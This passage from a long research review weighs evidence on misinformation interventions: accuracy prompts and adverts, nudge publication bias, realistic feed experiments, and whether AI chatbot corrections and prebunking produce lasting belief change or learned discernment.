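| Standard conversation | As above, with a newer model | 14.6 |
| Single message | The AI wrote one tailored message, with no conversation | 11.8 |
| Unrelated topic | The conversation was about something else, such as cats and dogs | 1.4 |

Only the version without facts did clearly worse than the standard conversation. Among people who had leaned towards believing their theory, 16.5% leaned against it after the standard conversation, compared with 5.7% after the version without facts. That version still lowered belief by 3.8 points, although some of this may not be a real effect, since belief fell by 1.4 points even when people talked about something else. The experiment could only detect large differences, of about six or seven points, so friendliness or a neutral tone may still help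 a little.

The single message had an estimated 79% of the full conversation's effect. This challenges the idea that people must work through an argument in dialogue before it changes their minds. Most participants apparently just needed to read a good reply to the reasons they had given.

Supporters of questions can fairly object that the version without facts was not Socratic. Its instructions banned evidence and critical thinking, and told the AI to make clear that it thought the theory was false. The AI mostly used stories, analogies and appeals to emotion, such as asking people to think of the victims of 9/11. A Socratic chatbot would encourage critical thinking and keep its opinion to itself.

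One comparison in the first experiment comes closer to testing a reflective prompt. Participants in the standard version, who wrote out their evidence before first rating their belief, gave an average rating of 80.5, compared with 82.5 in a version where the rating came first. Chance could explain this gap, so asking believers for their evidence seems to have done little to shake their confidence. But they were asked only for supporting evidence, and asking what would count against the theory might have worked better.

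### Whether the two sets of findings conflict

Costello and colleagues measured belief in one theory and didn't test whether participants could judge a new one. Li and colleagues measured the quality of discussion on policies that have no agreed right answer. An AI could do well on either measure and fail on the other. Skill at judging claims matters as well as belief. Hugenroth and colleagues cite a month-long MIT study in which conversations with AI reduced belief in misinformation at the time but didn't build a lasting ability to recognise it.

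There is a conflict over what to do for somebody who is wrong about a fact, but the evidence favours telling them the answer. Questions can reveal that a person has no good evidence for a belief, but they can't supply the date of a photograph or the number of births in a day. BIT's trial is the most direct comparison of the two approaches on problems with better and worse answers, and the chatbot that gave answers did better on three of the four. Its failure on the magazine problem is a reminder that giving answers only helps when the answers are good.

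Facts and reflection may also work better together. Costello and colleagues reanalyzed the 2024 experiment and found that the AI's evidence had a larger effect on people who were more willing to revise their beliefs. The effect grew by 3.7 points for each standard deviation of willingness. They measured willingness about 12 days after the conversation, so the direction of cause is uncertain. But the result fits the Smith School experiment, in which thinking about truth and seeing good evidence improved people's judgment only when combined.

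An AI can include evidence in its questions. Some people think the Moon landing was fake because the flag seems to wave in a photograph, even though there is no wind on the Moon. The AI could ask why they trust the photograph, but it would be more useful to mention that a rod along the flag's top edge held it out, then ask whether that changes what the photograph shows. Researchers could test whether asking the question helps more than stating the fact by giving half the participants each version, then testing everyone without the AI on the original belief and on new claims.

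## The case that the effects are too small and fragile to matter

The dispute over whether reminders, notes, flags or questions work best matters only if some of them make a real difference outside a survey. Sceptics doubt that any do, arguing that published effects shrink when other teams repeat the experiments, and shrink much further on real platforms.

Most of the evidence for this case concerns accuracy prompts and short adverts, because researchers have tested these most often and at the largest scale. It applies less to context notes, which cut later reposts of a post by nearly half, or to conversations with AI about conspiracy theories. Those effects are substantial where they occur, so the doubt is about how many posts and people they reach.

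### Repeating an accuracy-prompt experiment

In 2021 Roozenbeek and colleagues repeated the COVID-19 experiment that Pennycook and colleagues had published a year earlier. They kept the procedure and analysis, and replaced only a few outdated headlines with ones the original team supplied.

The first round of the replication had 701 participants, enough for a 90% chance of detecting an effect three-quarters the size of the original. The prompt raised sharing discernment by only 0.005 on a scale from 0 to 1, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about two times in three. A second round added 882 people, and the estimate for the combined sample of 1,583 rose to 0.015. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large 1.7% of the time. People who had seen the prompt were 1.4 times as discerning as people who hadn't, compared with 2.8 times in the original study.

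Testing twice makes a false positive more likely, and the 1.7% figure isn't adjusted for this. A simple correction halves the usual threshold from 5% to 2.5%. The main result still passes, but the same analysis in a different software package narrowly fails (2.6%), and so does a comparison of participants' average scores (4.4%). Roozenbeek and colleagues also calculated that the data were about 1.7 times as likely if the prompt works as if it does nothing, so someone who started with even odds should end up only about 63% sure that it works.

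The prompted groups in the two studies were about equally discerning. The ratio fell because the unprompted group was more discerning in the second study. People may have learned to recognise false claims about COVID-19 as the pandemic went on. If so, a prompt could still help with a new subject, but less so the longer the subject stays in the news.

Roozenbeek and colleagues also questioned what the original result meant. The original team had predicted that the prompt would mainly reduce the sharing of false headlines, but their paper reported more sharing of true ones and didn't mention the prediction. The replication found the predicted pattern, with hints that the effect was concentrated in the first few headlines. In the Association for Psychological Science's *A 'Nudge' May Not Be Enough to Counter Fake News Online*, Roozenbeek speculated that such prompts are easily weakened by outside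 influences, including the passage of time.

Pennycook and Rand's 2022 meta-analysis found that prompts mainly reduce the sharing of false headlines, which suggests that the pattern in the 2020 paper was the exception. In the eight experiments that recorded headline order, leaving out the first four headlines lowered the effect on discernment only from 0.047 to 0.045, which is good evidence against fading.

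In *Nudging Social Media toward Accuracy*, Pennycook and Rand also reply, less convincingly, that independent replications add less for online studies than for laboratory ones, because it isn't clear what anyone gains when a different group runs an identical survey. But a different group may recruit different people, and in Pennycook and Rand's own results the prompt's effect varied with who was recruited. It averaged 0.030 in their more representative samples, twice the replication's 0.015, and was considerably larger among workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small paid tasks.

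An online atlas of replications lists one other attempt, in Kyrgyzstan, India and the United States, to repeat the experiment by Pennycook and colleagues. It records both replications as "mixed", and the effect did not appear in the Kyrgyz sample. Overall, the evidence suggests that accuracy prompts affect sharing intentions, but less than the first papers reported.

### Publication bias in nudge research

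Sceptics see accuracy prompts as one case of a wider problem with nudges. The main meta-analysis of nudging, by Mertens and colleagues, covers more than 200 studies and 440 effect sizes, according to *The Effectiveness of Nudging and Its Ethical Implications*. Mertens and colleagues concluded that nudges are an effective and widely applicable way to change behaviour, but they also found moderate publication bias, which arises when positive results are more likely to be published than negative ones.

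Publication bias can greatly exaggerate an effect even if every researcher is honest. Suppose a nudge has a true effect of 0.1 standard deviations, and many teams test it on two groups of 50 people. With groups that small, an estimate must reach about 0.39 to be statistically significant. If journals print only significant results in the expected direction, every published estimate will be at least about four times the true effect.

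In *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022) reanalysed the data from Mertens and colleagues with a method that averages over many possible models of publication bias. After this correction, they found no evidence that nudges work. Szaszi, Higney and colleagues (2022) published a second response on the same day, *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions*. They want researchers to find out under what conditions nudges help.

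Corrections of this kind rely on guesses about the missing studies. DellaVigna and Linos avoided most of this guesswork by obtaining the complete records of two "nudge units", teams that test nudges for governments. *Exploring open science practices in behavioural public policy research* reports their finding that nudges in academic journals raised take-up of whatever they were promoting by 8.7 percentage points on average, compared with 1.4 points in the nudge units' 126 trials, which covered 23 million people. DellaVigna and Linos attribute the gap mainly to selective publication and to academic studies that were too small.

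Defenders of accuracy prompts can fairly reply that Pennycook and Rand's meta-analysis included unpublished experiments. An average across every kind of nudge, from default settings to reminders, is also a poor guide to the effect of any one kind. And the nudge units' effect of 1.4 percentage points was reliable, an 8% increase over the rate without a nudge. Platforms should still expect a published effect to shrink, perhaps by a lot, when they apply the intervention to millions of people.

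### Tests in more realistic feeds

Surveys also differ from social media in what they show people. In most surveys, people see equal numbers of true and false headlines, one at a time, and answer questions about each. In a real feed, false news is rare and people scroll past nearly everything. If a prompt's effect lasts for only the next few posts, it could wear off before the user sees a false one.

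*Nudge-based misinformation interventions are effective in information environments with low misinformation prevalence* (Butler, Prike and Ecker, 2024) tested a nudge on 1,387 Americans. Participants scrolled through a simulated feed where they could like, share, comment on or ignore posts, while their count of imaginary followers rose and fell. Half first read a message saying that more than 80% of American adults think it very important to share only accurate content, and then rated a false headline about a newborn named after an emoji.

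The feeds contained different proportions of false headlines. In the table, p is the probability that chance alone would produce a difference at least as large as the one observed.

| False headlines | Other posts | Effect of the prompt on sharing discernment |
|---|---|---|
| 12.5% (10 of 80 posts) | 40 true headlines, 30 social posts | Improved (p = 0.008) |
| 20% (10 of 50) | 40 true headlines | Improved (p = 0.001) |
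| 50% (40 of 80) | 40 true headlines | Unclear (p = 0.062) |

Butler and colleagues had expected the prompt to work best in the feed with the most false headlines. They suggest that such a feed may already remind people to think about accuracy, so the prompt adds less. But the differences between the feeds could easily be due to chance (p = 0.47), so we can safely conclude only that the prompt wasn't less effective when false news was rarer. Across all three feeds, people without the prompt had 1.44 times the odds of sharing a false headline. Someone who would share 10% of the false headlines without the prompt would share about 7% with it. Sharing of true headlines barely changed.

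This answers part of the sceptics' objection, but the conditions still favoured the prompt. It came immediately before the feed, and Butler and colleagues had made it more explicit than usual so they could detect an effect. In the 12.5% feed, sharing differed little between the two groups by the end of the session. The prompt also had no clear effect on likes.

A similar experiment with 1,524 Americans gave a weaker result. In *Examining accuracy-prompt efficacy in combination with using colored borders*, participants scrolled through a feed of mostly social posts. A standard accuracy prompt raised sharing discernment by 1.7 percentage points, at the edge of statistical significance (p = 0.05), and reduced the sharing of false news by a relative 8.8%. It didn't change how people treated the social posts, which may reassure platforms worried about losing engagement.

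A third group received the prompt and saw purple borders around every news post, to show that accuracy matters for those posts. The borders made people share and like news more, whether it was true or false, and engage less with everything else. An AI tool that highlights doubtful posts could have the same side effect if people notice the colour but not the reason for it.

### Whether people share out of habit

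Even a realistic survey may miss the people who spread the most false news. In 2023 the psychologists Ceylan, Anderson and Wood argued that much sharing is habitual and that frequent sharers come to do it automatically. A reminder changes people's goals, but habitual sharing can continue regardless of those goals. The psychologists reported that in one experiment, the 15% of participants with the strongest habits accounted for 39% of the misinformation shared. If reminders don't work on this group, they leave much of the sharing of misinformation unaffected.

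That experiment showed 839 people 16 headlines. Half the participants judged the accuracy of every headline before deciding what to share, and the other half made their sharing decisions first. Ceylan and colleagues concluded that considering accuracy does not deter habitual sharing.

*Report #12* (2025) from Transparent Replications, a project that checks recent psychology papers, finds that the data don't support this conclusion. Judging accuracy first made participants more discerning on average. The analysis then tested whether the improvement differed between people with stronger and weaker habits, and found no significant difference. This doesn't show that people with strong habits failed to improve, because the test would have given the same result if the reminder had helped everybody equally. The estimated improvement was very slightly larger for people with stronger habits, though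 chance could easily explain that.

Transparent Replications found other problems. One of the four questions that measured the habit of sharing news asked about reading news instead. The paper also compared strong habitual sharers with "weak" ones, but it defined the weak group by a score below the scale's minimum, so no participant could belong to it and its figures were a statistical model's predictions.

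The original researchers dispute how serious these problems are, but in their reply they describe a slight change in sharing among both high and low habitual users, which fits the critics' reading at least as well as their own. Transparent Replications decided not to repeat the study because its hypotheses were too unclear to test, but notes that the findings could still be true.

There is little evidence that reminders work on habitual sharers, though nobody has shown that they fail. Pennycook and Rand acknowledge that they don't know how well reminders work on "super-spreaders", who share very large amounts of misinformation, because their surveys may not include such people.

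### Accuracy adverts on Facebook and Twitter

Trials on real platforms avoid many of these problems. *Reducing misinformation sharing at scale using digital accuracy prompt ads* (Lin and Pennycook, 2024) describes the two largest. In both, the researchers showed people the prompts as adverts and tracked what they then shared.

A team at Meta ran the Facebook trial on 33 million American users in early 2023. Over three weeks, half of them saw an average of 3.2 accuracy adverts in place of ordinary ones. The adverts included tips for thinking critically and a nine-second video that encouraged people to check for accuracy. The main outcome was whether a user shared any misinformation in the hour after the first advert. Meta counted a post as misinformation if fact-checkers, a panel of users or an automated classifier had flagged it.

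Among people who had shared misinformation in the week before the trial, the advert reduced the chance of doing so in that hour by 2.6%. In absolute terms, this was 5.7 basis points, or hundredths of a percentage point. The two figures together give the rates with and without the advert:

without the advert: 5.7 ÷ 0.026 ≈ 219 basis points, or 2.19%

with the advert: 219 − 5.7 ≈ 213 basis points, or 2.13%

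people reached for each sharer prevented: 1 ÷ 0.00057 ≈ 1,750

Among users who had shared misinformation in the previous week, the 95% confidence interval for the advert's effect is wide, running from one fewer sharer per 1,040 people to one fewer per 5,600. These users made up only 6.5% of the sample, and the advert had no detectable effect on the rest. Across the 16.5 million people in the treated group, the estimate comes to about 600 fewer people sharing misinformation in the hour after the first advert.

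Over the full three weeks, Lin and Pennycook found no significant difference between the groups. For the previous sharers, the confidence interval runs from a fall of 5.9 basis points to a rise of 1.9, so even the largest fall in that range is tiny. The measure is crude, though, because it only records whether a person shared any misinformation during the period, so a drop from six false posts to five would not show up.

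This is the sceptics' best evidence, but the trial also supports part of the case for reminders. Previous sharers shared about 3% fewer misinformation posts in the first hour. Their sharing of other posts fell much less, and that fall could be due to chance, so the adverts don't seem to have worked by making people reluctant to share anything. Treated users also reported thinking more about accuracy when they read posts.

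#### Repeating the prompt

If each advert works for only an hour or so, the obvious remedy is to show more of them. The Twitter trial, run by academics in 2021 and 2022, tested this on 75,763 active users who had recently shared low-quality or questionable content. The treated group was meant to see about three adverts a day for at least eight days, drawn from 50 videos so that people wouldn't learn to ignore them. The group shared 3.7% less low-quality content. Only about 60% of its members saw any adverts, and the estimated reduction among those who did was 6.3%. The effect did not fade during the campaign.

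The figure of 75,763 combines three experiments. A fourth, larger one found no effect among 81,290 less active users who hadn't recently shared low-quality links. Across all four, the reduction is only 0.8%, which could be due to chance. Lin and Pennycook reply that an advert can't stop people from sharing misinformation they weren't going to share anyway. That is a fair reason to report the groups separately, but it also means the 3.7% reduction applies only to a campaign that targets people known to share such links.

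The outcome measures were also rough. Two of the three experiments measured a post's quality by the website it linked to. The other counted how often Canadians who had supported a protest against vaccine rules shared hashtags related to the protest. A hashtag can express a political opinion without making a factual claim, so sharing fewer of them isn't necessarily a gain in accuracy. Lin and Pennycook say the results were similar when they counted links to low-quality websites in all the experiments. But they found no significant change in the proportion of users' posts that were low quality, which is closer to a measure of discernment.

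#### Whether small effects can add up

Lin and Pennycook defend the size of the effects by comparing them with those of other adverts. In more than 600 experiments by large advertisers on Facebook, the median increase in purchases and similar outcomes was 5%. Companies pay for effects of this size, so a platform or a health agency might reasonably pay for them too. Lin and Pennycook also expect pop-ups and banners to work better than adverts, which people can scroll past without noticing.

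Their other argument is that effects multiply as posts spread. A person who doesn't share a false post also prevents their followers from passing it on. A simple model shows how much this could matter. Suppose each share leads to R further shares on average, with R below 1, and a prompt cuts everyone's sharing by a fraction e. For every original share there would have been without the prompt, the total number of shares is then

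(1 − e) / [1 − R(1 − e)]

With e = 0.026, the total falls from 2 to about 1.90 (5%) when R = 0.5, and from 10 to about 7.9 (21%) when R = 0.9. The trials could easily miss these reductions because treated and untreated users see each other's posts.

But the model assumes that the prompt affects everyone whenever they might share, whereas the Facebook result covers a single hour and a small minority of users. The high value of R also applies to posts spreading widely, which few posts do. So small effects could add up if a platform could keep renewing the prompt without annoying people or losing their attention. Neither trial attempted this for more than about three weeks.

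### Adverts with no detectable effect

Other advertising campaigns have had no detectable effect. Roozenbeek, Lasser and colleagues (2025), in *Misinformation interventions and online sharing behaviour*, tested a 30-second prebunking video about emotional manipulation. They chose it because it had reliably improved people's judgment in earlier experiments. In two Twitter campaigns, they targeted 967,640 users in total with either this video or one about how children learn.

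The researchers found no meaningful change in what people posted or shared. In the first campaign, about 0.47% of the links people posted led to unreliable websites, whichever video the researchers had assigned them.

But most of the targeted users never saw either video. To protect privacy, Twitter showed the adverts to only about 30% of the accounts on the researchers' list and filled the remaining places with similar users. Only about a quarter of the users shown the adverts watched, so at most 7.5% of the people in the analysis saw the video, and the researchers couldn't tell which ones. If the video had cut the sharing of unreliable links by 10% among viewers, the average for the whole group would have fallen by at most 0.75%. The null result is weak evidence that prebunking fails, as Roozenbeek and colleagues say.

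Their data are more useful as a warning about analysing trials like this. They compared the emotions in people's retweets before and after the second campaign began, using periods that ranged from an hour on each side to the whole study. The effects were statistically significant for some periods but not others, and some changed direction. With so few viewers in the sample, these effects were almost certainly noise. A researcher who chose the period after seeing the results could have reported a success.

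This criticism matters for accuracy prompts because their best field results come from short periods. The Facebook trial's result covers a single hour. An earlier Twitter experiment sent users a private message asking them to judge a headline, and measured an improvement over the next 24 hours. A short period is defensible in principle, since nobody expects a reminder to hold people's attention for weeks. But researchers need to choose the period before they see the data, and they shouldn't generalize a result that holds only for an hour to misinformation on the platform as a whole.

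Roozenbeek and colleagues also explain why even a good intervention might barely change what people share. It can only affect people who share misinformation, and only if they do so by mistake, not for political reasons. They also have to be open to the message, pay attention to it and, before the effect wears off, come across a false post they would otherwise have shared. If 6.5% of users share misinformation, as in the Facebook trial, and half of those remaining fail each of the four other conditions, only 0.4% of users could change their behaviour.

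They conclude that it may be more realistic to ask whether such videos protect the people who see false claims, since far more people see false claims than share them. An intervention with a larger effect on sharing may also work in the wrong way. They cite a quiz about spotting internet trolls whose players retweeted less of everything for a week afterwards.

A lasting change in what people see would avoid effects that wear off. So Kurek, Budak and colleagues (2025), in *Follow Nudges without Budges*, tried to persuade people to follow a reliable source, whose posts would then keep appearing in their feeds. They targeted adverts on X at followers of five prominent accounts that had spread false health claims. The adverts recommended either the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the main US public health agency, or Those Nerdy Girls, a group of women scientists who explain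 health research. Some adverts simply invited people to follow the account, while others urged them to "break the bubble" and explore something new.

X showed the adverts 28,582 times, and people clicked 296 times, or about 1%. The version with the highest click rate, which combined the "break the bubble" message with the CDC, reached 1.56%. Kurek and colleagues could count new followers only for Those Nerdy Girls, because X had restricted researchers' access to data and the CDC declined to share its list of followers. They found three new followers, and the adverts for that account cost about $490, or roughly $164 per new follower.

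The trial can't show whether following a better source would have improved anyone's beliefs, because almost nobody followed one. It also tested one delivery method on an unusually difficult audience. A platform could recommend reliable accounts without paying for adverts, which would remove most of the cost, but it would still have to interest the 99% who didn't click.

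## Whether the gains last and whether users learn

The Facebook adverts had no detectable effect over three weeks, but a platform can at least repeat a reminder. Short-lived effects are a bigger problem for AI tools meant to correct people's beliefs or teach them to think critically.

The gains from such a tool could last in three ways. People may still disbelieve a false claim weeks after the AI corrected it. They may keep behaving differently, for instance by sharing fewer false posts. Or they may judge new claims better without the AI. Only the third shows that they have learned a skill.

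### Whether corrected beliefs stay corrected

The best evidence that gains can last comes from Costello, Pennycook and Rand's *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), an experiment whose components the same team later tested separately. The treatment was much more intensive than a note or a prompt. The language model GPT-4 Turbo tried to talk each participant out of a conspiracy theory they believed, over three rounds of conversation that took about eight minutes in all. A control group talked to it about a neutral topic.

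In the first of the paper's two main experiments, belief fell by 16.8 points more in the treated group than in the control group, on a 0-to-100 scale. Average belief had barely changed when participants answered again ten days and two months later. The 95% confidence interval rules out a rebound of more than about 2.3 points by two months. About 14% of participants didn't complete the follow-up, but the effect would still be 12.7 points if all of them had returned to their original beliefs. In the second experiment, which had no follow-up, belief fell by 12.3 points.

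The journal *Science* has since attached a formal warning to the paper. Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern* says that the researchers applied their rules for screening participants inconsistently, and that problems with the public dataset made some published figures hard to reproduce. The researchers told the journal about the inconsistencies themselves, and they say the findings hold up in a reanalysis, according to Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*. The corrected data that Costello, Pennycook and Rand released in September 2026 cover 2,044 believers instead of 2,190. The accompanying summary still gives a fall of about 20% that lasted two months, but the exact figures above come from the original analysis and may have changed. *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, from the ADL, an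 American group that campaigns against antisemitism, also reports a lasting reduction.

Other AI corrections have faded much faster. In *Althea*, Churina, Jaidka and colleagues (2026) randomly divided about 640 Americans into three groups. One read an AI's verdict on each claim and its sources, another chose what to check as they explored the evidence with the AI, and the third read unrelated news. Ten days later, the researchers tested everyone who returned, this time without the AI.

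| Group | Accuracy straight after the task | Same claims, ten days later | New claims, ten days later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated news | 58.2% | 49.3% | 61.4% |
| AI verdict | 85.2% | 57.5% | 60.8% |
| AI-guided exploration | 84.1% | 58.3% | 58.7% |

On claims that people had already checked with the AI, its advantage over unrelated news shrank from about 26 points to about 9. The effects of the conspiracy dialogues may have lasted longer because each dialogue dealt at length with one belief the person already held and answered their own reasons for it. Participants in the Althea experiment judged several claims chosen by the researchers, and many may have forgotten the answers. The studies also measured different outcomes, and a person's belief can remain weaker on a 100-point scale even if they can't recall the correct verdict.

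The effects of ordinary fact-checks also vary in how long they last. *Chatbot Engagement Does Not Always Beget Metalearning* (Jaidka, Mujtahid and colleagues, 2026) cites Porter and Wood, who found that fact-checks in four countries still improved beliefs two weeks later, and Carey and colleagues, who found that the effects of fact-checks about COVID-19 disappeared within weeks.

### How fast prebunking fades

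The effects of prebunking have to last, because people receive it before they meet the false claim. Linegar, Sinclair and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Authored Prebunking Against Election Rumors*, tested how long they last around the 2024 American presidential election. In the study, 5,432 registered voters either read an article written by GPT-4o or talked to a chatbot that used the same material. The treated group's material rebutted rumours about non-citizens voting or about dead people on the voter rolls, while the control group's covered other voting topics. Everyone then read two real articles that made the false claims.

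Belief in the rumours was 0.32 points lower in the treated group than in the control group, on a scale from 0 to 10. More than half of that gap came from the control group, whose belief rose by 0.19 points after they read the articles. The treated group's belief fell by 0.13 points. One to three weeks later, after the election, the gap was 0.20 points among the 81% of participants who answered again.

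That looks like a loss of a little over a third, but the 95% confidence interval for the later gap runs from about 0.05 to 0.36, so the effect may have nearly vanished or not faded at all. The chatbot and the article performed similarly against the rumours, but only about a tenth of participants got the article, too few to detect a small difference.

Prebunking also raised people's confidence that votes across the country would be counted accurately, by 0.16 points. After the election this gain was only 0.08 points, which could be due to chance. Forgetting is one possible reason. Another is that voters on the winning side become more confident in an election once they know the result. Republicans' confidence rose by roughly a full point relative to other voters', several times the effect of the prebunking. The prebunked and control groups both learned the result, so it couldn't create a difference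 between them, but it could easily hide a small one.

A platform could repeat the message when its effect fades. Supporters of inoculation, who compare it to a vaccine, call this a booster dose. Linegar and colleagues cite Bowles and colleagues (2025), who reduced susceptibility to political misinformation with a sustained series of treatments. That supports giving several doses, but it doesn't show that a booster restores an effect that has faded. To test that, researchers would have to wait until the effect had shrunk, give a random half of the participants a second dose, and test everyone again later.

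Jaidka and colleagues ran a related test in Singapore, using corrections instead of prebunking. After a week, some participants received the same kind of correction again and others received a different kind. The two groups did not differ significantly. Because both groups received a second correction, the test can't show whether a second correction is better than none.

### Whether behaviour stays changed

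There is much less evidence on lasting changes in behaviour. The 2024 conspiracy dialogues changed what people said they intended to do, which is the weakest kind of behavioural evidence. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, asked participants to write mock social media posts, which is closer to real behaviour. Conversations in which the AI argued against a conspiracy theory had a large positive effect on these posts. But the posts had no real audience, and one post is little evidence of what the same person will share next month. The best field evidence is discouraging, since X users whose posts received a context note went on posting as much misleading content as before.

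Habits of checking might last even if particular corrections don't, but the measure used by Churina and colleagues doesn't establish this. They report that people who had explored evidence with the AI still used more checking strategies ten days later, such as looking into a source or comparing perspectives. But they define persistence as the absolute size of the change between the end of the session and the follow-up, so a large number means that the habit changed a lot after the session, whether it grew or faded.

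Immediately after the session, use of each strategy was 1.39 to 1.53 standard deviations higher than in the control group. The reported "persistence" was about 1.35 to 1.55. If the definition of persistence is accurate, a complete return to old habits would produce numbers like these. The definition may just be badly worded, but until the researchers report the direction of the change, nobody can tell whether the habit lasted.

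### Whether people judge new claims better alone

Some results on belief look like learning. In the 2024 experiment, belief in a set of 15 well-known conspiracy theories fell by about 3 points after a conversation about a single theory. Linegar and colleagues found that prebunking one kind of election rumour lowered belief in the other kind by 0.48 points, and by 0.44 points after the election. But the rumours were all false, and the conspiracy theories were the sort of claim the AI had just argued against. People may have become better at judging claims, or they may have learned to doubt anything that sounds like election fraud or a conspiracy. Only a test that includes true claims can distinguish discernment from this response bias.

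Two studies from the MIT Media Lab used such a test. In *Can dialogues with AI systems help humans better discern visual misinformation?* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2025), 80 people judged whether news headlines with pictures were real or fabricated. Their accuracy rose from about 60% to 90% after they discussed the items with an AI, but fell back to 60% when they judged four new items without it. One short session had not measurably improved or harmed their ability to judge headlines on their own.

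The same researchers then tried more practice in *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2026). They recruited 105 people from the United States and Britain for three sessions, in weeks 0, 2 and 4. After dropouts and failed attention checks, 67 remained.

In each session, participants first judged four items alone, two real and two with AI-generated pictures and captions. They then discussed each item with a GPT-4o chatbot, which could search the web and tried to persuade them of the right answer. Finally, they judged four new items alone. Before the study, the researchers removed the six items the chatbot got wrong, so it was more reliable than a chatbot would be on the open internet.

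| Measure | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|
| While using the AI, average of three sessions | +21.3 points |
| Alone, after using the AI, week 4 compared with week 0 | −15.3 points |
| Alone, before using the AI, week 4 compared with week 0 | −6.8 points (could be chance) |

The help remained effective, with a gain of 22.4 points in week 0 and 26.1 in week 4. Unaided accuracy afterwards fell almost entirely on fabricated items, by 12.9 points every two weeks. On real items it fell by only 1.5 points, which chance could explain. People weren't simply drifting towards answering "real", because that would have raised their accuracy on real items.

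Many participants thought they were learning. Rani and colleagues classed 27% of participants as starting out sceptical of the AI and becoming more confident in it. One person in this group said in week 0 that the AI hadn't taught them anything, and in week 4 that it had taught them to compare many credible sources. These categories are loose, though. The paper uses the same quote from the same participant to illustrate both growing scepticism of the AI and growing dependence on it.

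### Whether AI erodes people's skill

Rani and colleagues conclude that AI help may degrade people's ability to detect misinformation in the long run. Their experiment can't show this, because it had no group that did the same tasks for a month without AI. People may put less effort into their third paid session than their first. Participants also judged the last items at the end of a 40-minute session, when they were tired, and the researchers mention fatigue as a possible cause. The study used only 49 items, so a slightly harder set of fakes in week 4 could also explain part of the fall. Each person judged only four new items at the end of a session, so the 15.3-point fall amounts to about 0.6 of an item per person.

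If the AI had eroded a lasting skill, people should also have been less accurate at the start of later sessions, two weeks after they last used it. Their accuracy at the start of the week 4 session was 6.8 points lower than at the start of week 0 (95% confidence interval from 15.3 points lower to 1.7 points higher), which is consistent with serious erosion or with none. The drop seems to be concentrated just after people use the AI, which fits tiredness or temporary reliance better than the loss of a skill.

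The Althea experiment has the comparison group that the MIT study lacks. On new claims after ten days, both AI groups scored about the same as a control group that had only read unrelated news. For people who had explored evidence with the AI, the reported test statistics imply a difference from the control group of between roughly 10 points worse and 5 points better. A single session therefore probably didn't cause a loss as large as 15 points. It also didn't leave people overconfident, since confidence in both AI groups had fallen back to around the control group's level.

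Jaidka and colleagues tested a chatbot against a control group in the United States, India and Singapore. Participants saw genuine photographs with false captions. For example, one caption described a photograph of Ukraine's president meeting Singapore's president as a visit by New Zealand's prime minister. The chatbot asked people a question at each of five steps and gave its verdict only at the end. A second group got a written explanation, and a third got only links to sources. The chatbot produced the largest immediate gain in discernment, though the gain was small (0.097 standard deviations). All three treatments slightly reduced people's willingness to share false claims.

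A week later, 2,142 people judged items without help, and no treatment had a lasting benefit. Relative to the control group, discernment in the chatbot group had fallen by 0.100 on a five-point scale (p = 0.09). Jaidka and colleagues argue that this is probably a real decline specific to the chatbot. Even if they are right, it doesn't mean that the chatbot left people worse off. Their figure compares two gaps:

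change relative to control = (later gap between chatbot and control) − (earlier gap between chatbot and control)

The earlier gap was about 0.07 in the chatbot's favour, so a change of −0.10 leaves a later gap of about −0.03, which is close to zero. Most of the "decline" is the original gain disappearing.

The stronger results come from individual countries. In India, the chatbot group's decline was about as large on claims the chatbot had never discussed, which would be worrying if it held up elsewhere. In Singapore, the decline was confined to claims that people had seen before. In the United States, people who had originally used the chatbot showed discernment about 0.4 points higher when they judged further claims later in the second session. This difference was larger than the overall decline, though chance could explain it (p = 0.06). The researchers also found no significant difference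 between countries. So many comparisons will usually produce a few striking results, and the ones here are inconsistent about the chatbot's effect.

The evidence that these AI tools fail to teach is fairly strong. It comes from several experiments with different designs, and BIT's trial also found no measurable benefit once the AI was gone. There is only weak evidence that the tools make people worse, but these studies can't rule out harm from heavier use because nobody in them relied on an AI every day for months. Rani and colleagues point to research by Budzyń and colleagues (2025) on doctors who used AI in colonoscopies and became worse at finding precancerous growths without it. Someone who asks a chatbot about every suspicious post might be in a similar position.

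### What might teach people more

In the study by Churina and colleagues, one group did judge new claims well after ten days. These 321 people had checked claims themselves without Althea, using any websites or tools they normally would. They scored 77.1% on the new claims, compared with about 60% in the other groups. The researchers suggest that people learn more from producing an answer than from receiving one, an idea with a long history in memory research.

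This could be an important result, but the comparison is not fair. The researchers recruited this group later instead of randomly assigning people to it. Only 45.8% of its members returned for the follow-up, compared with 67% to 75% of the others, and those who did may have been the keenest or most capable. They had also practised under much the same conditions as the final test, whereas the AI groups lost a tool they had been using. Searching alone also carries a risk, since Aslett and colleagues (2024), cited by Churina and colleagues, found that searching online to evaluate a false claim can make people believe it more.

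If people learn by doing the work, an AI that makes them do some of it should teach more than one that just persuades them. Rani and colleagues looked for signs of this by having a language model label the conversational moves in each dialogue and comparing the labels with people's accuracy on fabricated items. People did better alone afterwards if the AI had asked guiding questions (a correlation of 0.29). They did worse if it had asked how confident they were (−0.42) or played devil's advocate (−0.24, which could be chance).

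These correlations are poor evidence of cause. The reported percentages imply that each one is based on only 48 cases. Guiding questions appeared in 40 of those, so their apparent benefit depends on comparing them with the other eight. The researchers also considered 21 possible moves, and testing that many would produce about one result below p = 0.05 by chance even if none of them mattered.

A more serious problem is that guiding questions correlated even more strongly with accuracy before the conversation (0.46) than after it. A conversation can't improve an answer already given. Rani and colleagues suggest that people were learning from one session to the next, but a simpler explanation is that the chatbot, which was responding to people's first answers, talked differently to those who were already right. It might also have asked about confidence more often when people were struggling.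 To find out, researchers would have to decide at random which participants get guiding questions.

Jaidka and colleagues' chatbot asked questions at every step and still produced no lasting benefit, so questions alone may not be enough. They propose an AI that demonstrates the whole checking procedure once, then leaves out more steps with each new claim, over several days or weeks, until the user is doing all of them. Churina and colleagues suggest that the AI could also quiz people between claims, or ask them to work out a verdict again instead of showing it. A fair trial would randomly assign people to gradually withdrawn AI help, full AI help every time, or practice without AI, then test everyone alone on new true and false claims.

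## Whether they work across party lines

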